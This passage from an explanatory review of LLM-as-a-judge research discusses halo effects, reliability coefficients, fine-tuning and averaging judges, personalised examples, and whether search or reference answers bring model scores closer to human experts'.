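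Although the two methods were similarly accurate, they produced different verdicts in 24% of Luna's cases, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation, since Luna gave different verdicts on 11 of 82 cases when the researchers repeated the same requests. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

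Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy rather than halo. Sunkavalli tested halo directly by having six cheaper judges score 125 of the Brazilian essays with a separate request for each skill. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, also found that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria at once. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring each criterion separately changed the scores substantially but left the ranking of the chatbots much the same.

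Halo can fall without any gain in accuracy. A judge that scores an essay one point too high on grammar and one point too low on argument shows no halo there, but its errors are as large as those of a judge that scores both one point too high. And if the human ratings also contain halo, a judge with a similar general impression may match them better than one that separates the criteria. For ranking items by total score, the cheaper single request is therefore often good enough. Separate requests are more useful when a student or developer needs to know which quality is weak.

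### What a judge may know but not report

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that newer judges do separate criteria when they score one at a time. It tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on the SummEval news summaries, which experts and crowdworkers had scored so differently. The way both models separated the four criteria was closer to the experts' scoring than to the crowdworkers', but neither model reproduced which criteria were most closely related in the experts' scores.

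The researchers also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. For each criterion, they found the features that were active mostly on summaries that experts had scored well, or mostly on those scored badly. When they repeated the search for the same criterion on different summaries, the two sets of features overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap was only 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen.

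This shows that the models' internal activity contains different information about the four qualities, but it is weaker evidence that the models applied the criterion in the prompt. The researchers chose the features for each criterion by comparing them with the experts' scores on that criterion, so the sets of features could differ even if the model processed a summary in the same way whichever criterion the prompt named.

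Fluency showed the largest gap between the scores the models gave and the information in their internal features. The models' fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, with Krippendorff's alphas of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. When the researchers trained a simple predictor on the internal features and the experts' ratings, it reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60 on other summaries. The rubric may partly explain the gap, because it instructed judges to penalise formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. A judge can therefore fail on a criterion because of how the prompt defines it, even when the model has the information it needs.

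### What a reliability coefficient measures

Some researchers assess judges with reliability coefficients from educational testing, which don't require correct answers. One of these, Cronbach's alpha (not Krippendorff's), measures how closely the scores on different parts of a test rise and fall together. The halo effect can raise it. For example, a judge that gave each essay the same score on all five skills would have a Cronbach's alpha of 1, the maximum, as long as scores differed between essays.

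KR-20 is the version for yes-or-no questions:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / v)

K is the number of questions on the checklist, p is the share of responses that pass a given question, and v is the variance of the responses' total scores. The formula does not depend on whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested the reliability coefficient KR-20 on short science answers built from known parts, so the correct verdict on every checklist question was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned verdicts in a usable format for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. A researcher who saw only the first figure might have wrongly blamed the judge for poor reliability.

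Zhu then simulated judges with the same error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. Average KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. When answers are about equally good, their totals differ mainly by chance, so KR-20 is low even if the judge makes few mistakes.

The same problem affects comparisons between criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* used a different reliability measure and found values of 0.34–0.53 for the understandability of chatbot replies, compared with 0.70–0.87 for other qualities in the same dataset. It treats values below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that this measure also depends on how much the replies differ, so the low values alone can't show that the models judge understandability badly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared only ten leading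 models. On three of four sets of questions, differences between the models explained 1.9–4.2% of the variation in judges' scores.

Feuer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing Cronbach's alpha for several judges on the same benchmark. But Zhu points out that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because repeated errors can raise alpha.

Error rates on each checklist question are more informative, although measuring them requires correct answers to compare against. Zhu's judge marked a required fact as present in 10.4% of the cases where it was missing, but almost never missed one that was there. Five of the 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a researcher would know which to rewrite first.

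## What brings a model's scores closer to a person's?

A judge's scores can be wrong in their level or in their order, and fixing one may not fix the other. In the earlier example, the rater gave four ideas 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the strict judge gave them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding a point to each of the strict judge's scores corrects them all. An erratic judge that gave the ideas 3, 2, 5 and 4 would also miss every score by one point. But its average already matches the rater's, so it has no offset to remove, and rescaling its scores can't put the ideas in the rater's order.

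A researcher can correct the level with a simple formula:

corrected score = a + b × judge's score

The researcher estimates the intercept a and slope b from items that a rater has also scored. This takes little data. If the gap between judge and rater has a standard deviation of one point, 25 shared items give the average gap with a standard error of 0.2 points. As long as b is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the items or the correlation with the rater. For the judge of patent drafts described earlier, subtracting 3.4 points would bring its scores for disclosure strength closer to the attorney's, with which they had a correlation of 0.62. Subtracting an offset wouldn't help on claim strength, where the judge had almost no offset and a correlation of 0.10.

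### Training widened the scores more than it reordered them

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested several remedies on its dataset of medical advice. It fine-tuned three open-weight models, Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, adjusting their internal weights using answers with human scores. Some versions also had preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two outputs.

| Version of the judge | Spread of scores compared with people's | Angle to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
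|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.32 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 88.3° | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.07 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, with preference training | 1.08 | 87.1° | 0.132 |
| Trained, with scored examples in the prompt (Sarvam-M only) | 0.63 | 88.1° | 0.184 |

The untrained judges gave most answers similar scores. Fine-tuning spread their scores slightly more widely than people's, but the angle between the two sets of scores stayed close to 90°, the angle for unrelated scores. For Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, 17–30% of the change in scores only exaggerated the model's existing ranking. At most 3.5% moved the scores towards people's, and the rest did neither.

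The angle probably understates the improvement, because it covers all four criteria at once and reflects the direction in which the judge matches people worst. The correlation rose by more than half, but from a very low starting point. Some of that rise may come from selection, since the reported results are for the best version of each model at each stage.

Fine-tuning also made some results worse, which the averages don't show. The correlation with people's scores for completeness fell from 0.134 to 0.079, and scores for accuracy spread more than twice as widely as people's. Only two versions improved on all four criteria, and both combined fine-tuning with human-scored examples. One of them reached a correlation of 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. Rescaling a fine-tuned judge's scores afterwards never reached that figure, so the examples seem to have taught the judge more than how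 high or low to score overall. But the researchers tried combining fine-tuning with examples only on Sarvam-M.

### More judges, same blind spots

Another common remedy, which the researchers tested on their main dataset, is to average several judges' scores. The figures below are correlations with the mean of two raters, converted from the published angles. The last column is an estimate from the pooling formula.

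| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One other rater | Five other raters (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Averaging judges' scores helped on every criterion, and on task quality two judges were enough to beat one rater. On the other two criteria, hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, the researchers extrapolate that no number of similar judges would match one rater. The pooling formula, which closely fits the published results for hallucinations, instead implies that a very large group of judges would roughly match one rater, reaching about 0.49 on hallucinations and 0.42 on linguistic acceptability.

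One rater is a low standard for a group of judges, though. Five raters would correlate at about 0.62 or 0.63 on these criteria, far higher than five judges. Averaging more judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share, so the result moves closer to the judges' common view, which differs from the raters'.

### Three ways to imitate an expert

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of making Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals like a particular expert:

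- **Examples in the prompt.** The model sees a few proposals with that expert's scores, and its weights stay the same.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.
- **Model editing.** AlphaEdit calculates a change to some of the weights so that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen prompt. It limits the change to directions that should barely affect the model's other knowledge. Such methods normally correct facts, but here the "fact" was an expert's score for a proposal.

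The table shows the share of exact matches on other proposals.

| Method | Average of nine experts | Lowest expert | Highest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 16.1% | 2.3% | 33.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.1% | 10.9% | 43.5% |
| Model editing | 29.4% | 20.3% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 33.3% | 21.5% | 45.9% |

Editing raised exact match from 17.9% to 27.9% when all scores were pooled rather than averaged over experts. It did better than fine-tuning for five experts, by at most 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning did better for the other four, by 26 points for one of them. The model matched that expert's scores 9% of the time with only the rubric, 20% after editing and 46% after fine-tuning.

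Lin and colleagues suggest that editing the model is enough when an expert already scores much like it, and that fine-tuning is better when their scores differ more. Their results only partly support this, because fine-tuning worked better than editing for the two experts whom the unedited model matched least, but also for the two it matched most.

The editing results may also be too favourable. With the same number of edits for every expert, average accuracy peaked at 25.4%, after six edits. The higher average in the table suggests that the researchers used the best number of edits for each expert. If they chose those numbers by looking at the test scores, luck would account for some of the gain.

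A single edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, more than half of the peak improvement. One example can hardly teach a model how an expert ranks proposals, so much of the gain may come from learning which score the expert usually gives. A baseline that always predicts the expert's most common score in the training examples would help settle this. If it matched 30% of the scores, the more elaborate methods would have added little.

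### Why didn't the experts' own criteria help?

Telling the model how an expert makes decisions lowered its average accuracy in a study by Lin and colleagues. They asked the experts to describe their criteria and explain their scores for some sample proposals, then included this text in the edits. Compared with edits that described only an expert's background, adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and by 3.2 percentage points on average over all nine. Adding both the criteria and the explanations lowered it by 5.1 points.

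Their main explanation is that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words. A technical expert might write "I look for feasible ideas" but be unable to explain why one prototype seems more plausible than another.

Other explanations are possible. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described a standard they hadn't applied, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters may also make poor use of long descriptions. And the problem could lie in model editing, since the researchers tested the criteria only as part of that method and didn't put them into the prompt of a stronger model.

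The drops are also small in absolute terms. The published percentages suggest that adding the criteria reduced the number of correct scores by one to three for six of the seven experts, and by eight for the other. This is reason to doubt that stated criteria help much in this set-up, but it doesn't show that expert judgement can't be written down.

A larger benchmark, *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), tested models on 1,381 research ideas with expert judgements of novelty. The models gave reasons closely resembling the experts', but significantly different scores. Tacit knowledge could explain the difference, but so could a score offset, as with the medical-records idea, which two judges described in much the same way but scored 2 and 4.

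### One expert's scores or everyone's?

Hirota and colleagues tested whether a judge matches an expert better when the examples in its prompt come from that expert. A *personalised* judge's prompt included up to nine of the expert's own scores on the same criterion, while a *mixed-expert* judge's prompt included scores from other experts. All the examples came from the same field as the idea being judged but from different patents. The table compares the personalised judges' results with the mixed-expert results given earlier, again using overlap with the expert's top half for Qwen3 and Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-5 mini.

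| Criterion | Top half, mixed | Top half, personalised | Alpha, mixed | Alpha, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Need validity | 61.1% | 61.9% | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% | 0.235 | 0.233 |

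If a judge scores consistently higher or lower than the expert, alpha falls but the overlap does not, so comparing the two helps to separate how strictly the judge scores from how it ranks the ideas. On need validity, giving the judge the expert's own scores more than doubled alpha but hardly changed the overlap, which suggests that the judge mainly learned how strict the expert was. On market size, both measures improved, so the judge probably also learned something about which ideas the expert preferred. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two measures come from different models.

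Need and market size are also the criteria on which the experts differed most in strictness. When a prompt mixes their scores, similar ideas may have a 1 from one expert and a 3 from another, and the prompt doesn't indicate which standard the judge should follow.

Innovativeness shows the opposite pattern. Because the experts agreed on it most consistently, other experts' scores should have been nearly as useful as the target expert's own. That explains why personalisation didn't raise alpha, but not why the overlap fell by 12 points. Part of the fall may be noise, because many ideas tie when there are only five possible scores, and the choice of which tied ideas count as the top half can be arbitrary. The published overlap figures also have no confidence intervals.

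When two experts agreed more, their personalised judges also tended to give more similar reasons (a correlation of 0.31). Mixed-expert judges showed almost no such pattern. The method needs only a handful of scores per criterion, so it is practical to try where experts have different standards. Those scores should be refreshed from time to time because experts' scoring changes.

### Does it help to look things up?

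A judge can learn from examples how an expert scores, but not whether a claim is true or whether someone has already published an idea. Web search should help most with plain facts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers, inserted errors into one answer of each pair, and had models compare the two. Their system splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and checks it by web search.

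With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o picked the answer without inserted errors 63% of the time, and fact-checking raised this to 81%. With a longer prompt that also had the model write its own answer first, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, and fact-checking added only 2 points. Human raters were right 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. On this task, fact-checking can therefore make a model's choices more accurate but less like those of the raters, who missed some of the errors.

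A researcher can also give the judge a *reference answer*, a good response to the same request. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 fairly small judges and five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. Average agreement with people was 72.3% with a standard prompt and 74.0% when the prompt included a reference but few instructions for using it. It rose to 79.1% when the prompt instructed the judge to check facts against the reference and compare each answer with it.

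How much a reference helped depended on the task. On HREF, a test of following instructions that comes with human-written references, the best prompt without a reference reached 77.3% and the best with one reached 82.7%. On MT-Bench's conversations, the figures were 76.5% and 76.7%. A reference probably helps more when good answers resemble one another than when people could reasonably like very different ones.

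Judges also don't always follow a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in wrong reference answers and found that judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead. That would be useful if the reference were mistaken, but it is a problem when the reference contains recent or specialised information that the model lacks.

### Search and novelty

The evidence that search raises agreement with experts on novelty is weak. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether 32 research ideas were novel. It matched the experts' labels 75% of the time when its prompt contained expert-labelled examples with reasons, and 81% when the prompt also contained the most relevant papers for each idea, a difference of two ideas. The test also favoured including the papers, because the experts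 had based their labels only on the papers provided.

In a second test, on 58 ideas that were not novel, the choice of papers seemed to matter a lot. When the full search system ranked papers by whether they shared an idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, the judge recognised 90% of the ideas as not novel. When the system ranked papers by general relevance, the judge recognised only 14%, although about eight of the ten papers were the same. Perhaps the missing papers were often the decisive ones. However, a judge that called every idea "not novel" would have scored 100%, so this test can't show whether better search also makes the judge call novel ideas "not novel".

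*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used a larger set of 98 research proposals with expert novelty ratings. Three model judges that received ten retrieved papers per proposal correlated at 0.391 with the experts. The same models, without the papers and with a different rubric, reached 0.362 to 0.383. By the pooling formula, another expert would have reached only about 0.33, so the models may have matched a person even without retrieved papers. A judge that predicted everything the experts' ratings had in common would have reached about 0.64, so the models still had room to improve.

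The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists similar results, with correlations with experts of 0.384 for a literature-based novelty score and 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini. These correlations may be low partly because the experts' ratings are noisy. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) found that two experts gave the same score out of ten only 19.6% of the time in the proposals' original ratings. Agreement may also fall when a judge finds an earlier paper that the experts didn't know about.

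More extensive search may help a model match people's overall decisions about research. In *InnoEval*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model predict whether conferences had accepted 217 papers, given only the papers' ideas. It was right 40.6% of the time without search and 42.4% with ordinary search, both worse than tossing a coin. Their full system, which reached 75.6%, searches papers, websites and code, extracts the relevant evidence, and combines the views of five simulated reviewers. It was less accurate when it searched only papers, so the broader search helped, but so did the other parts. On 60 ideas that experts scored separately, the system's scores were closest to theirs on clarity and furthest on significance. There is no such breakdown for the system without search.

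### Choosing a remedy

The best fix depends on what the model lacks, so it helps to compare its scores with a human rater's on a few dozen items first.

| What the criterion depends on | Remedy to try first | What is still untested or unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself, such as clarity | Correct any score offset, then add scored examples | Five judges together still fell short of one rater on how natural a text sounds |
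| Outside knowledge, such as facts or novelty | Supply evidence and explain how to use it | Whether search improves agreement on market size |
| An uncertain outcome, such as which method will work | Train on recorded outcomes instead of ratings | Whether such training works for business ideas |
| Values, such as how much a need matters | Use examples from the person or group whose judgement matters | How long a personalised judge stays accurate as people change their minds |

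Averaging several judges' scores is worth trying for any of these criteria if the judges make different errors, but it can't supply knowledge they all lack.

Researchers could use the patent competition's ideas to run the missing test of market size. The same judge would score each idea twice, once from the description alone and once with figures on potential customers and existing products. Half the experts would receive the same figures. If the figures moved the judge's scores closer only to those experts' scores, the earlier disagreement would have come mainly from missing information. If the judge's scores moved closer to neither group's, the experts were probably weighing the same facts differently from the judge.
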